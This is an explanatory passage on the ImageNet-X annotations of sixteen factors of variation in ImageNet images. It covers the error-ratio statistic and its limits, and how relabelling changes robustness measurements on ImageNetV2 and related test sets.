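To find out whether darkness makes a model's mistakes more likely, researchers need to know which pictures are dark in the whole test set, not just among the mistakes. Even if many of the mistakes are dark pictures, dark pictures could be just as common among the images the model gets right. For *ImageNet-X*, Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) had annotators mark sixteen factors of variation in all 50,000 validation images and 12,000 random training images. These factors are ways an image can differ from typical images of its class. The researchers then measured how often models fail when each factor is present.

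### Three prototypes and a list of factors

Annotators saw each image next to three prototypes of its class, because it is hard to say what is unusual about a picture of a cow, for example, without seeing other cows. The prototypes were the images that ResNet-50 had classified correctly with the highest probability. Annotators ticked every factor that set the image apart from the prototypes, described the differences in a phrase, and named the main difference in a word or two.

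For one picture of a cow, the annotator ticked pose, partial view, object blocking, smaller, background and colour. The description was "cow in water at the beach", and the short summary was "beach, far-away".

The table lists all sixteen factors. "Ticked" is the number of validation images for which annotators chose the factor, and "top factor" is the number for which it counts as the main difference.

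| Group | Factor | How the image differs from the prototypes | Ticked | Top factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position and visibility | Pose | The object has another pose or another place in the frame | 39,862 | 15,031 |
| | Partial view | The edge of the picture cuts off part of the object | 1,504 | 640 |
| | Object blocking | Another object hides part of it | 219 | 80 |
| | Person blocking | A person or a hand hides part of it | 105 | 60 |
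| Size | Smaller | The object fills only a small part of the picture | 2,866 | 1,449 |
| | Larger | The object dominates the picture | 390 | 151 |
| Surroundings and light | Background | The background is different | 35,467 | 14,743 |
| | Multiple objects | There is at least one other prominent object | 1,837 | 41 |
| | Brighter | The light is brighter | 95 | 45 |
| | Darker | The light is darker | 515 | 123 |
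| The object itself | Colour | The object has another colour | 12,995 | 6,138 |
| | Pattern | It has another pattern, such as stripes | 15,401 | 5,938 |
| | Texture | Its surface is different, as on a shorn sheep | 878 | 283 |
| | Shape | It has another shape | 1,889 | 675 |
| | Subcategory | It is a distinct type or breed within the class | 3,606 | 586 |
| The picture | Style | The picture is, for example, a sketch | 574 | 44 |

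The researchers checked whether sixteen factors were enough by looking at the short summaries. The 20 most common summaries, such as "close-up", "top-view" and "grass", all fit a factor on the list. This is only weak support, because people who have just gone through a list of factors tend to think in its terms.

Annotators ticked pose for 80% of the images and background for 71%. Almost any two photographs differ in these ways, so a tick for pose can mean that a bus is upside down or just that it is further to the left.

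### Choosing one factor per image

An image with six ticks would count towards six factors, and it would be unclear which mattered. For most of their analysis, the researchers therefore used one top factor per image. They used a text encoder to find the ticked factor whose name most closely matched the annotator's description. For the cow, the top factor would probably be background, since the description mentions water and a beach.

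The method measures how similar the words are, which can differ from how important the factor is in the picture. For example, annotators ticked "multiple objects" for 1,837 images, but it became the top factor for only 41 of them, or 2%, compared with 57% for "person blocking". A likely reason is that annotators name the second object. "Dog next to a bicycle" doesn't resemble the phrase "multiple objects", while "man holding a fish" is close to "person".

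The last column adds up to 46,027 images with a top factor. About 3,000 of the other 3,973 are probably the prototypes, three for each class.

The researchers repeated their main analysis with all the ticked factors and report that the conclusions hold. Meta AI's project page, *Understanding model mistakes with human annotations of ImageNet*, offers the annotations and a software package to load them. The code supports both ways of counting.

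### The error ratio

To compare factors, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues divide a model's error rate on images with a factor by its error rate on all images:

error ratio = (1 − accuracy on images with the factor) / (1 − overall accuracy)

A ratio of 1 means the model fails as often on these images as it does on average, and a ratio of 2 means it fails twice as often.

The same number also shows how common the factor is among the mistakes. Let F stand for "the image has the factor" and W for "the model is wrong". The formula above is P(W | F) / P(W), and the definition of conditional probability gives P(W | F) = P(F and W) / P(F). Therefore

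error ratio = P(F and W) / (P(F) × P(W)) = P(F | W) / P(F)

The last expression is the share of mistakes that have the factor, divided by the share of all images that have it.

One vision transformer in the study has an accuracy of 84% and a ratio of about 2.1 for its worst factors, which include texture. Its overall error rate is 16%, so its error rate on images with texture as their top factor is 2.1 × 16%, or about 34%, which is 95 of 283 images. The second form of the ratio gives the same answer. The model makes 8,000 mistakes on 50,000 images, and the 95 texture mistakes are 1.19% of them. The 283 texture images are 0.57% of all images, and 1.19 divided by 0.57 is again about 2.1.

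With only 283 images, the estimate has a noticeable margin of error. For an error rate p on n images, the 95% margin is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For p = 0.336 and n = 283, this is 5.5 percentage points. The error rate on texture images could therefore be between 28% and 39%, and the ratio between about 1.8 and 2.4. The ratio is clearly above 1, but it can't be distinguished from the ratios of about 2.02 that the same model has for its other weak factors.

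The estimate for multiple objects is much less precise because it rests on only 41 images. A model with a ratio of 2 would fail on 32% of them, or 13 images. The margin of error is 14 percentage points, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9.

Small groups also make models look more different than they are. For multiple objects, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues report a ratio of 2.03 for ResNet-50 and 1.22 for SimCLR, a self-supervised network, and conclude that the type of training matters for this factor. If the models' overall error rates are about 24% and 30%, they misclassified about 20 and 15 of the 41 images, a difference that could easily be chance. Counting every image ticked for multiple objects would be much more reliable, because the margin of error for 1,837 images would be only about 2 percentage points.

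### Two limits built into the ratio

A model can't fail on more than 100% of a group, so the ratio can't exceed 1 / (1 − accuracy), which is 6.25 at 84% accuracy and 2 at 50%. This explains some strange values in the paper's breakdown by kind of object. For birds, ResNet-50 has a ratio of 11.9 for each of object blocking, person blocking and shape. That is the maximum for a model with an error rate of 8.4% on birds, so ResNet-50 must have failed on every bird picture with one of these top factors. There can't have been many such pictures, because object blocking is the top factor for only 80 images across all 1,000 classes. The many ratios of 0.0 in the same breakdown probably come from tiny groups too.

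The second limit applies when every image has a single top factor. Let s be the share of images with a given top factor and r the error ratio for that factor. If images without a top factor form a group of their own, the overall error rate is the average of the groups' error rates, weighted by their sizes. Dividing by the overall error rate gives

Σ s × r = 1

If some ratios are above 1, others have to be below it. Pose has a ratio below 1, and the researchers describe models as robust to pose. But an image gets pose as its top factor only if the annotator found nothing else about it more striking, and such an image is probably easier than average to classify. The ratio therefore doesn't show that models can recognise objects in strange poses, such as a bus lying on its roof. The paper cites earlier research in which strange poses led networks to misclassify objects.

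The formula also gives each factor's share of the mistakes. Texture, subcategory, multiple objects and the two kinds of blocking are the top factor for 1,050 images. If the vision transformer has a ratio of 2 for all five, they account for about 340 of its 8,000 mistakes, or 4%. Pose, with a ratio of about 0.75, would account for 1,800. Bringing all five weak factors down to a ratio of 1 would correct about 170 mistakes and raise accuracy by 0.3 points. The weak factors are the better guide to what is difficult for a model, but most of its mistakes are on images that differ from the prototypes mainly in an ordinary way, such as pose. The weak factors cover more images if we count every factor ticked for an image, not just the top one. Subcategory alone would then cover 3,606 images and, with a ratio of 2, about 1,150 mistakes.

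### What 2,200 models have in common

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues used the annotations to evaluate 2,200 trained models. For 209 of these, they plotted accuracy on each factor against overall accuracy. The models differed in design, training data and training method, but those with similar overall accuracy had very similar accuracy on each factor. Most did worst on subcategory, texture, object blocking, multiple objects and shape. They did comparatively well on pose, pattern, brighter, darker, larger, partial view, background and colour. The best models were almost as accurate on person blocking and style as they were overall, though these results are based on only 60 and 44 images respectively.

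The researchers also compared the error ratios of four groups of models:

- **Supervised models trained only on ImageNet** were the reference point, with texture, subcategory and blocking as their worst factors.
- **Supervised models trained on more data** were more accurate on every factor. Their error ratios were similar to those of the first group, apart from a better result on person blocking.
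- **Self-supervised models** had slightly lower ratios on seven factors, including texture, subcategory and object blocking.
- **Models trained with robustness methods** were no more accurate on the individual factors than their overall accuracy would suggest. These methods include CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, and AdvProp, which adds images that researchers have altered to fool the network.

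More data therefore mostly improves general accuracy and leaves the order of difficulty about the same. The result for robustness methods is more surprising, because they are meant to help with unusual images. However, many of them target artificial noise and distortions, while ImageNet-X contains ordinary photographs.

Classifiers' weaknesses also vary by kind of object. The vision transformer's mistakes on dogs were associated with multiple objects in the image and differences between breeds, while its mistakes on household goods and clothing were associated with style, darkness and texture. These comparisons involve fewer images than the overall ones, so only results for the larger groups deserve much trust.

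Deeper ResNets had lower ratios than shallower ones on most factors but a considerably higher one on object blocking. In the EfficientNet family, nearly all the ratios rose with model size. Larger EfficientNets are generally more accurate, so their ratios can be higher without their failing more often on unusual images. Suppose a small model fails on 30% of all images and 48% of texture images, and a large one on 10% and 25%. The large model makes about half as many mistakes on texture, but its ratio is 2.5, compared with 1.6 for the small model. The ratio rises because models improve on easy images first, which leaves their remaining mistakes concentrated on hard ones.

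### Changing the training images

Comparing finished models can't show which part of their training caused a difference. To test one part directly, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues trained ResNet-50 many times with the same settings and the same order of images. They varied only the random starting point and the strength of one data augmentation, which is a random change to the training images meant to make a network less sensitive to that change. They tried three:

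- **Random crops** show the network only part of an image. The smallest permitted crop ranged from the whole image, which means no cropping, down to 8% of its area, which is the usual setting.
- **Colour changes** alter brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, and sometimes turn the image grey or invert its bright areas.
- **Blur** smooths away fine detail. At the strongest settings, the blur was heavier than researchers normally use.

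Each change lowered the error ratio for some factors and raised it for others.

| Augmentation | Ratio fell | Ratio rose |
|---|---|---|
| Random crops | Pose, partial view, pattern | Subcategory, smaller |
| Colour changes | Colour, darker, larger | Pose |
| Blur | Texture, subcategory, colour | Pose |

The table leaves out the effect of crops on robustness to background because one caption in the paper describes the cropped networks as both less and more robust to it.

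Some of the gains are easy to explain. A network that has seen many cropped objects should handle partial views better, and one that has learned from blurred pictures can't rely much on texture. The researchers found the losses more surprising, and concluded that an augmentation that improves accuracy on some factors always lowers it on others that seem unrelated.

But that conclusion doesn't follow from the ratios, because their weighted average is always 1. If one factor's ratio falls, at least one other must rise, even if the network has improved on everything. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images have an unusual texture, and the change cuts a network's error rate from 20% to 19% on the ordinary images and from 60% to 30% on the texture images.

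| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on 900 ordinary images | 20% | 19% |
| Errors on 100 texture images | 60% | 30% |
| Overall error rate | 24% | 20.1% |
| Ratio for ordinary images | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Ratio for texture images | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The ratio for ordinary images went up even though the network made fewer mistakes on them. In the experiments, stronger colour changes raised the ratio for pose, the largest group, only from about 0.78 to 0.82. An increase that small could result from the gains on colour and darkness alone.

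Blur could make a network seem better at handling texture when it isn't. If heavy blur raises the overall error rate, the ratio of the texture error rate to the overall rate can fall even if the network fails on just as many texture images as before. The charts for these experiments give only ratios, so they don't show whether the error rate rose for any factor. Anyone who repeats the experiment should also report the error rate for each factor.

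### One annotator and a model's choice of prototypes

Each image was judged by one trained annotator. The researchers had several people review a subset to check the quality, but they don't report how often the reviewers agreed. Two comparisons suggest that the ticks depend a good deal on who made them and how that person understood the form.

The first is between the training and validation images. The researchers describe the two sets as having similar factors, but in their published counts, annotators ticked pattern for 57% of the training images and 31% of the validation images. Chance can't explain such a gap in samples this large. ImageNet's organisers collected both sets by the same method, so the annotators probably worked differently in the two rounds. The form had changed slightly between rounds, with pose split into two boxes for the training images.

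The second comparison is with ReImageNet, where Volkov and colleagues found several ImageNet classes in 16,666 validation images. ImageNet-X's annotators ticked "multiple objects" for only 1,837. Part of the difference is because they were supposed to tick it only for prominent objects. The prototypes may also contribute. If all three prototypes of a desktop computer also show a monitor and a keyboard, a fourth picture with the same equipment isn't unusual. The factor therefore measures whether an image has more objects than is normal for its class, so it can't be used to count crowded pictures.

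Choosing the prototypes with ResNet-50 creates a different problem. The annotations describe how an image differs from those that ResNet-50 classifies most easily, so ResNet-50 could be expected to do worse on the images that differ most. The researchers found that 115 more accurate models classified the prototypes correctly 99.4% of the time on average, so the prototypes are easy for other networks too. But models trained on the same labels may all learn to treat the same kinds of images as typical. In the "black-footed ferret" class, only one of the 50 images shows the wild species, so the prototypes are probably domestic ferrets, and the one correct image would look unusual by comparison.

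The comparison between factors still has some value. Pose differs from the prototypes in four out of five images, but models don't do badly on images where it is the main difference, so being different from a prototype is not enough to cause mistakes.

### Unusual images and wrong labels

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues scored the models on ImageNet's original labels, so some of the mistakes counted in their ratios are errors in the labels, not the models' answers. To see how much this mattered, they treated the original labels as a model's answers and scored them against ReaL, the relabelling by Beyer and colleagues. The original labels were least accurate on the same factors as the models, and on every factor they were about as accurate as the best models. The researchers call this a possible explanation for the models' weaknesses.

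Wrong labels could raise a model's error ratio for texture even if unusual textures don't make it less accurate. Suppose a model names the object correctly in 92% of images, whether or not they have an unusual texture, and its answers never match a wrong label. If 10% of all labels are wrong, the model is marked wrong on 1 − 0.90 × 0.92, or 17% of images. If 25% of the labels for texture images are wrong, it is marked wrong on 1 − 0.75 × 0.92, or 31% of those. Dividing the second error rate by the first gives a ratio of 1.8 for texture.

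Wrong labels are to be expected in these groups because the annotators compared each image with prototypes of its labelled class, and the form had no box for "this is something else". An annotator comparing the school bus labelled "passenger car" with three railway carriages would have had to tick factors such as shape, colour and subcategory. A wrong label can therefore cause both the ticked factors and the classifier's apparent mistake.

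Mislabelled images are also common among classifiers' apparent mistakes in general. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, the original label was wrong for 28% of the images that one ResNet-50 misclassified, compared with 11.1% of all the images.

In its appendix, *ImageNet-X* also scores the models on the ReaL labels. The charts there appear to list the factors from hardest to easiest. If so, texture, subcategory and shape are the three hardest under ReaL, and all three were already among the five hardest under the original labels. Object blocking falls from third to twelfth, and multiple objects from fourth to eighth. The drop for multiple objects is expected because ReaL accepts more than one class per image. Object blocking has only 80 images, so its rank is uncertain under either set of labels. The evidence that the models are weak on texture, subcategory and shape is therefore better than the evidence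 for object blocking and multiple objects, though ReaL has errors of its own and relies partly on the original labels for animals.

ReImageNet and ImageNet-X cover the same 50,000 images, so researchers could combine them by leaving out the images with wrong labels, scoring the rest with multi-label accuracy and recalculating the ratios. This would remove most of the effect of faulty labels on the scores, but the ticks would still be based on prototypes chosen under the old labels.

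### Links with other test sets

If the factors describe real weaknesses, they should help explain how models perform on other kinds of images. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues calculated a similar ratio for five other test sets and measured how closely it followed the error ratio for each factor across models. A correlation of 1 would mean the two ratios rise and fall together perfectly.

| Test set | What it contains | Most closely related factors |
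|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | Household objects photographed in people's homes | Texture (0.98), subcategory (0.97), shape (0.96) |
| ImageNet-A | Natural images chosen because a model failed on them | Texture (0.96), shape (0.96), smaller (0.94) |
| ImageNet-R | Art, cartoons, origami and other renditions | Texture (0.93), shape (0.90), subcategory (0.90) |
| Greyscale | ImageNet images without colour | Colour (0.79), smaller (0.74), person blocking (0.72) |
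| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | Frames from videos | Texture, smaller and style (0.77 each) |

Both ratios have the model's overall error rate as their denominator, which alone can make them rise together, so the values above 0.9 are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose a weak model fails on 40% of ordinary images, 70% of texture images and 95% of ImageNet-A. Its ratios are about 1.8 for texture and 2.4 for ImageNet-A. A stronger model fails on 15%, 35% and 60%, which gives 2.3 and 4.0. Both ratios rose because the overall error rate fell by the largest proportion, and it would be wrong to conclude that unusual textures make ImageNet-A hard.

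The greyscale result is more convincing. Every factor's ratio has the same denominator, so the denominator can't explain why colour ranks first on the greyscale images. A better test for the other sets would compare only models with the same overall accuracy. The researchers hope that developers could improve results on other test sets by working on the factors alone, but the correlations don't show that this would work.

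### Household objects around the world

In 2023, several of the same researchers used the procedure to study why models recognise household objects less well in poorer homes. For *Exploring Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, Gustafson, Richards and colleagues annotated about 14,000 images from Dollar Street, a collection for which households in 54 countries photographed things such as toothbrushes, sofas and roofs. Given five guesses per image, the image-text model CLIP was up to 25.7% less accurate for some income groups than for others. Networks of other designs had similar gaps.

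Annotators ticked texture for 10.2% of the images from low-income homes, 4.2% from middle-income homes and 2.0% from high-income homes. The other factors differed much less. Accuracy dropped about three times as much for the quarter of classes whose factors varied most with income as for the quarter whose factors varied least.

The paper reports the error ratio minus 1, so 0 means no effect. A value of 2 means that a factor is three times as common among mistakes as overall, although the paper describes it as twice as likely. Across all incomes, CLIP's value was 0.88 for texture, 0.76 for occlusion and 0.73 for smaller objects. For low-income homes, the value for texture was 1.7, a ratio of 2.7.

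That figure may overstate the effect of texture. The paper gives a value of 7.2 for texture among sofas in Africa, which corresponds to a ratio of 8.2. If the comparison were with other African sofas, CLIP could have failed on at most 12% of them, since the ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the error rate. But these sofas are listed among the classes with the lowest accuracy, so the researchers must have compared the misclassified sofas with a broader set of images, in which unusual textures were rarer. If they did the same for income groups, texture would seem about twice as common among low-income mistakes even if it had no effect, because it is about twice as common in low-income images (10.2%) as in the whole collection (about 5%).

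An experiment gives more direct evidence. Gustafson and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained to rely less on texture:

| Images | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Trained to rely less on texture |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 32.2% | 33.0% |
| Unusual texture, low income | 25.2% | 29.3% |
| Unusual texture, Africa | 18.6% | 21.6% |
| Unusual texture, Asia | 24.4% | 25.0% |

The gain is largest where the annotations predicted it would be, which supports the idea that texture causes some of the mistakes. But only a few hundred low-income images have unusual texture, so a gain of 4.1 points is perhaps 10 to 16 images, and the study compared only one pair of networks.

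This time the form let annotators reject the label, and they did so for 2,476 images, or 18.1%. The researchers then asked people from several countries about these images. Annotators from the region where the picture was taken rejected the label 49.1% of the time and those from elsewhere 46.8%, so regional differences in what people call things don't seem to explain many of the disputes. About half of the disputed labels therefore failed a second check. These make up nearly 9% of all the images, which is similar to the error rates that several projects found in ImageNet.

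### Using the factors on newer models

Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2023), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, used the annotations to compare a ConvNet and a Transformer, each in a supervised and a CLIP version. Texture had the highest error ratio for all four models. The network design made little difference, but the two CLIP models had lower ratios than the two supervised ones, especially for shape, subcategory, texture, object blocking and darkness. The researchers consider this a significant advantage of CLIP, probably due to more varied training data, but warn that the ratio is relative to overall accuracy.

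A model with a lower error ratio can still make more mistakes, because the ratio is relative to the model's overall error rate. The supervised models had an accuracy of 85.5% and the CLIP models about 67%. If a supervised model has a ratio of 2 for texture, it fails on 29% of those images. A CLIP model with an overall error rate of 33% would need a ratio below 0.9 to fail on fewer, but every model in the study has a high ratio for texture. The CLIP models must therefore have made more mistakes on texture images than the supervised ones.

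CLIP's ratios may also be lower because of ImageNet's class names. A model that labels kayaks as kayaks loses accuracy on the "canoe" class, whether the picture is typical or unusual. Suppose a model fails on 15% of all images and 33% of texture images, a ratio of 2.2. If misleading names then make it lose 15% of its correct answers in both groups, the error rates rise to 28% and 43%, and the ratio falls to 1.6. The lower ratio makes the model look more robust, even though it is less accurate on both groups.

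Comparing models with the same overall accuracy is safer. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, did this with 84 CLIP models, 44 CLIP models that they or others had trained further on ImageNet, and 127 other models. Following research on effective robustness, they fitted a line that predicts accuracy on a factor from overall accuracy and checked which models lie above it. They used only the ten factors with enough images.

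CLIP models did better than the line predicts on subcategory, smaller objects, larger objects, colour, shape and texture. They did worse on pose and partial view, and about the same as other models on background. Models trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, did better on shape, while those trained on OpenAI's private collection did better on pose and background. Changing the amount of LAION data only moved models along the same line. Further training on ImageNet improved results on pattern and partial view but made them worse on texture and larger objects.

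This comparison answers the simplest objection to error ratios, but not the one about class names. A CLIP model that loses points because of class names will have an overall accuracy that understates its ability to recognise objects, so it may seem better than expected on difficult images. This can't explain the result for pose and partial view, where CLIP did worse than expected. Faulty labels are probably most common for texture and subcategory, and they should also lower CLIP's relative score there, because supervised models have learned to repeat some of them. Scoring all the models on corrected labels would show how much of CLIP's advantage remains.

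Volkov and colleagues extended the idea of ImageNet-X in 2026 by adding marks to ReImageNet. Annotators can mark an object as a toy or drawing, as a reflection, as recognisable only from text in the picture, as part of a group of five or more, or as immediately noticeable. Each mark belongs to a single object with checked labels, so a television reflected in a mirror doesn't make a whole barbershop picture unusual. The marks don't cover light, pose or texture, for which ImageNet-X remains the fuller record. ReImageNet's boxes give the size of each object, so researchers could use them to check ImageNet-X's "smaller" and "larger" annotations against a measurement.

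## What relabelling changes in measurements of robustness

ImageNet-X compares unusual and typical images within one test set. Most robustness tests instead compare a model's accuracy on the standard images with its accuracy on new images of the same classes, such as sketches or photographs taken in people's homes. Researchers call a systematic difference between the training and test images a distribution shift. The measured drop in accuracy from the standard images to the new ones depends on the labels of both sets as well as on the model, so relabelling either set can change it.

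### A second ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tried to produce as little shift as possible. Researchers had been tuning models on the same validation images for years, and the team wanted to know whether this had inflated the scores. They repeated the original procedure to make a new test set, ImageNetV2. They collected candidate images from the photo-sharing site Flickr, with upload dates similar to the originals, and had crowd workers judge them in grids, as in the original vote. Each grid also included some original validation images, so the team could compare how often workers accepted old and new images.

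At least ten workers judged each image. The original images had an average selection frequency (the share of workers who accepted an image) of 0.71. The researchers drew three sets of 10,000 images from the candidates, with ten images per class, and removed wrong labels by hand.

| Version | How the researchers chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
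| Matched frequency | To match the original selection frequencies in each class | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Threshold 0.7 | At random from images with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Top images | The ten with the highest frequency in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

"ImageNetV2" usually means the matched version, on which models lost 11 to 14 points. Chance can't explain this, since the margin of error on 10,000 images is at most about one point. A straight line fits the scores well:

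new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

For a model that scores 75% on the original images, this gives 63%. The most heavily tuned recent models gained slightly more on the new images than on the old ones. They should have gained less if tuning had inflated the scores, so Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were simply a little harder. In the table, the choice of images alone changed average accuracy by 14 points, which supports their conclusion.

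### Effective robustness

More accurate models usually do better on new images too, so a high score on ImageNetV2 doesn't show that a model is unusually robust. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore measured how far a model exceeds the score that its standard accuracy predicts. If acc₁ is a model's accuracy on the standard images, acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted ones, and β the curve that predicts acc₂ from acc₁ for ordinary models, then

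effective robustness = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

In one example, one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. The straight line for ImageNetV2 predicts 68.6% for the first and 79.7% for the second. Their effective robustness is therefore +6.4 and −3.7 points, even though the second model is more accurate on both sets. Taori and colleagues actually convert accuracies to a logarithmic scale before fitting the line, which works better for very accurate models. Their fit predicts that Noisy Student would lose 8.6 points on ImageNetV2. It lost 7.5, so its effective robustness was 1.1 points.

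A test of 204 models found that most methods for making models robust made little or no difference on natural images. Training on much more data sometimes helped, but only by about 1 or 2 points on ImageNetV2, and one model trained on 300 million images showed no benefit.

Label errors in the new set don't necessarily distort this measure. If 10% of the new labels are wrong and no model ever matches a wrong label, every model loses a tenth of its correct answers. The fitted curve drops too, so a model's distance above it shrinks by only a tenth. But when effective robustness is zero, we can't tell whether the models or the labels caused the drop in accuracy. Taori and colleagues assumed that a perfect classifier would score about equally well on both sets, because people had reviewed the images to keep only those with correct labels.

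Errors in the original labels distort comparisons more when the models were trained in different ways. ReImageNet's corrections raise the ImageNet accuracy of the largest SigLIP 2 model by 2.3 points but barely raise EVA-02's. The original labels therefore understate SigLIP 2's standard accuracy, which lowers the score expected of it on new images. If the new images had perfect labels, this could add about 2.5 points to SigLIP 2's effective robustness, more than Taori and colleagues found on ImageNetV2 for any of the models they highlight that were trained on extra data.

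### People and models on the same two sets

If the new images were impossible to classify, or their labels were worse, people should lose accuracy on them too. Shankar and colleagues tested this with 1,000 images from each set, mixed so participants didn't know which set an image came from. Five trained people labelled all 2,000 images, taking a median of 26 seconds on each. The researchers scored people and models by multi-label accuracy.

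| | All classes: ImageNet | All classes: ImageNetV2 | Objects only: ImageNet | Objects only: ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 82.5% | 72.8% |
| AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% | 92.3% | 86.7% |
| FixRes, trained on a billion Instagram images | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 98.3% | 97.8% |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
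| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 97.0% |

With several labels accepted per image, every model lost 5 to 8 points of accuracy, while no person lost as much as 1. The models' top-1 accuracy had fallen by 11 to 14 points, so accepting several labels removed perhaps half of the fall. The rest looks like a real weakness of the models. With 1,000 images, the margin of error for the difference between the sets is about 2 points, so the people may have lost slightly more than the table shows, but not as much as the models.

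The people who took the test also wrote its answer key. Three of them had reviewed the labels for both sets before avoiding the data for six months, and all five reviewed the labels again after the test. If they shared a false belief about a species, their wrong answers would be marked correct. Such errors can't explain much of the result, because FixRes also lost 5.9 points on objects, where knowledge of species doesn't matter, and 3.9 points on images that people typically labelled within a minute.

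Gaps in the answer key are a bigger concern for newer models. The expert panel removed nearly half of the ViT-3B mistakes it reviewed on each set, which cuts the drop in accuracy between the sets, in percentage points, by about half. For example, an error rate that had doubled from 4% to 8% would now double from 2% to 4%.

### Noise in how the images were chosen

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that the matched version of ImageNetV2 was harder for crowd workers than the original ImageNet, though it was meant to be equally easy. Ten votes give only a rough measure of an image's selection frequency, and the resulting errors don't cancel out.

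Suppose the candidate pool has 900 poor images, which half of all workers would accept, and 100 good ones, which 80% would accept. The original test set has 100 poor images and 900 good ones, because its organisers had already removed most poor images. The chance of getting exactly eight votes out of ten is 4.4% for a poor image and 30% for a good one. About 40 poor and 30 good images in the pool will therefore get eight votes, compared with about 4 poor and 270 good ones in the original set. A researcher who matches original images with eight votes to pool images with eight votes will often replace a good image with a poor one, even though their measured frequencies are identical.

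Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new workers judge each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images they included and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, so the new set was harder than intended. When they repeated the matching with only five of the original votes per image, the new set became harder still, and the fall in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14.

They then estimated how models would have scored if the true selection frequencies had matched. If s is an image's true selection frequency, the fall splits into two parts:

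original accuracy − new accuracy = (original accuracy − new accuracy adjusted for s) + (new accuracy adjusted for s − new accuracy)

The last bracketed term is the part due to the faulty matching. Using the 40 votes directly, the researchers reduced the unexplained fall from 11.7 points to 5.7. But 40 votes are still noisy, so some of the same bias remains. One statistical correction for this bias reduced the unexplained fall to 4.6 points. Another, which modelled the true frequencies, reduced it to 3.6 ± 1.5 points. By the last estimate, the faulty matching explains 8.1 of the 11.7 points.

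This is consistent with the human test. Engstrom and colleagues explain how harder images got into the set, and Shankar and colleagues show that trained people can still classify them. A model as robust as those people should not lose accuracy on images just because untrained workers accept them less often. The matching error is a good reason to doubt that models fail on new images of equal difficulty, but their failures on the harder images still show that they are less robust than trained people.

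The two explanations also overlap. Workers may reject an image because the object is small, because another object is more prominent or because the label is wrong. Some images therefore count towards both the matching error and the effect of multi-label scoring, so subtracting both effects from the original fall in accuracy would count them twice.

### Relabelling ImageNetV2

Anzaku, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement*, relabelled the matched version of ImageNetV2. For each image, two annotators chose from EVA-02's 20 highest-ranked classes, shown five at a time with example pictures. If the annotators disagreed or left out the original label, the image went to one of five more experienced annotators, who saw the earlier choices already ticked. The experienced annotators reviewed 6,425 of the 10,000 images.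 In the final labels, 47.9% of the images have at least two classes and 1.3% have none.

In a follow-up, *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024), Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues used these labels to rescore 315 models. Top-1 accuracy was about 6 to 14 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet. With multi-label accuracy, the gap was 0 to 11 points, and less than 1 point for 78 models. They concluded that the drop came largely from scoring images with several objects against a single label, an effect that Tsipras and colleagues had already found within ImageNet.

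However, the comparison is uneven because different groups relabelled the two sets. The follow-up used ReaL for ImageNet, in which only 16% of the labelled images have several classes. ReaL's creators left about half of the validation set unchecked, while Anzaku and colleagues' annotators looked at every image. In the 1,000-image samples that Shankar and colleagues labelled by one method, 30.0% of ImageNet images and 34.4% of ImageNetV2 images had several classes. Most of the difference between 16% and 48% therefore probably comes from the annotators. A model that names a small second object is more likely to get credit for it on ImageNetV2, which could hide part of a real fall in accuracy.

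It is hard to say how much this matters. EVA-02 scores 91.4% under both ReaL and ReImageNet, although ReImageNet records several classes in twice as many images. Accepting more classes should raise the score, but ReImageNet also corrects wrong labels that EVA-02 repeats, which lowers it, so the two effects may cancel out. Shankar and colleagues' estimate of 5 to 8 points is more trustworthy, because the same people labelled both sets by the same rules.

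Anzaku and colleagues also used a stricter measure, which takes as many of a model's top answers as the image has labels. This reduced the gap between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 to between 0 and 6 points. The measure groups images by their number of labels and weights each group equally, so the 161 ImageNet images with five labels together count as much as the 39,394 with one. The published formula can't be the one they used, because it averages over all 1,000 classes. A model that missed all five labels in an image would still get 99%, while the paper reports scores of around 70% on a synthetic test set. Models usually still did worse on ImageNetV2 when compared on images with the same number of labels, so extra objects don't explain the whole fall.

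### Drawings, reflections and text

Another way to avoid comparing two sets of labels is to look for unusual images within one relabelled set. Volkov and colleagues did this with ReImageNet's marks for drawings and toys, reflections, and objects identified by text, using only images with a single ImageNet class:

| Model | Kind | All 31,448 images | 410 drawings and toys | 228 reflections | 284 identified by text |
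|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Language | 77.9% | 75.6% | 75.4% | 87.3% |
| Qwen3-VL | Language | 76.0% | 74.6% | 77.2% | 91.5% |
| Gemma 4 | Language | 74.5% | 72.9% | 74.1% | 87.3% |
| SigLIP | Image-text | 88.5% | 84.9% | 90.4% | 95.4% |
| SigLIP 2 | Image-text | 89.1% | 84.9% | 91.2% | 96.5% |
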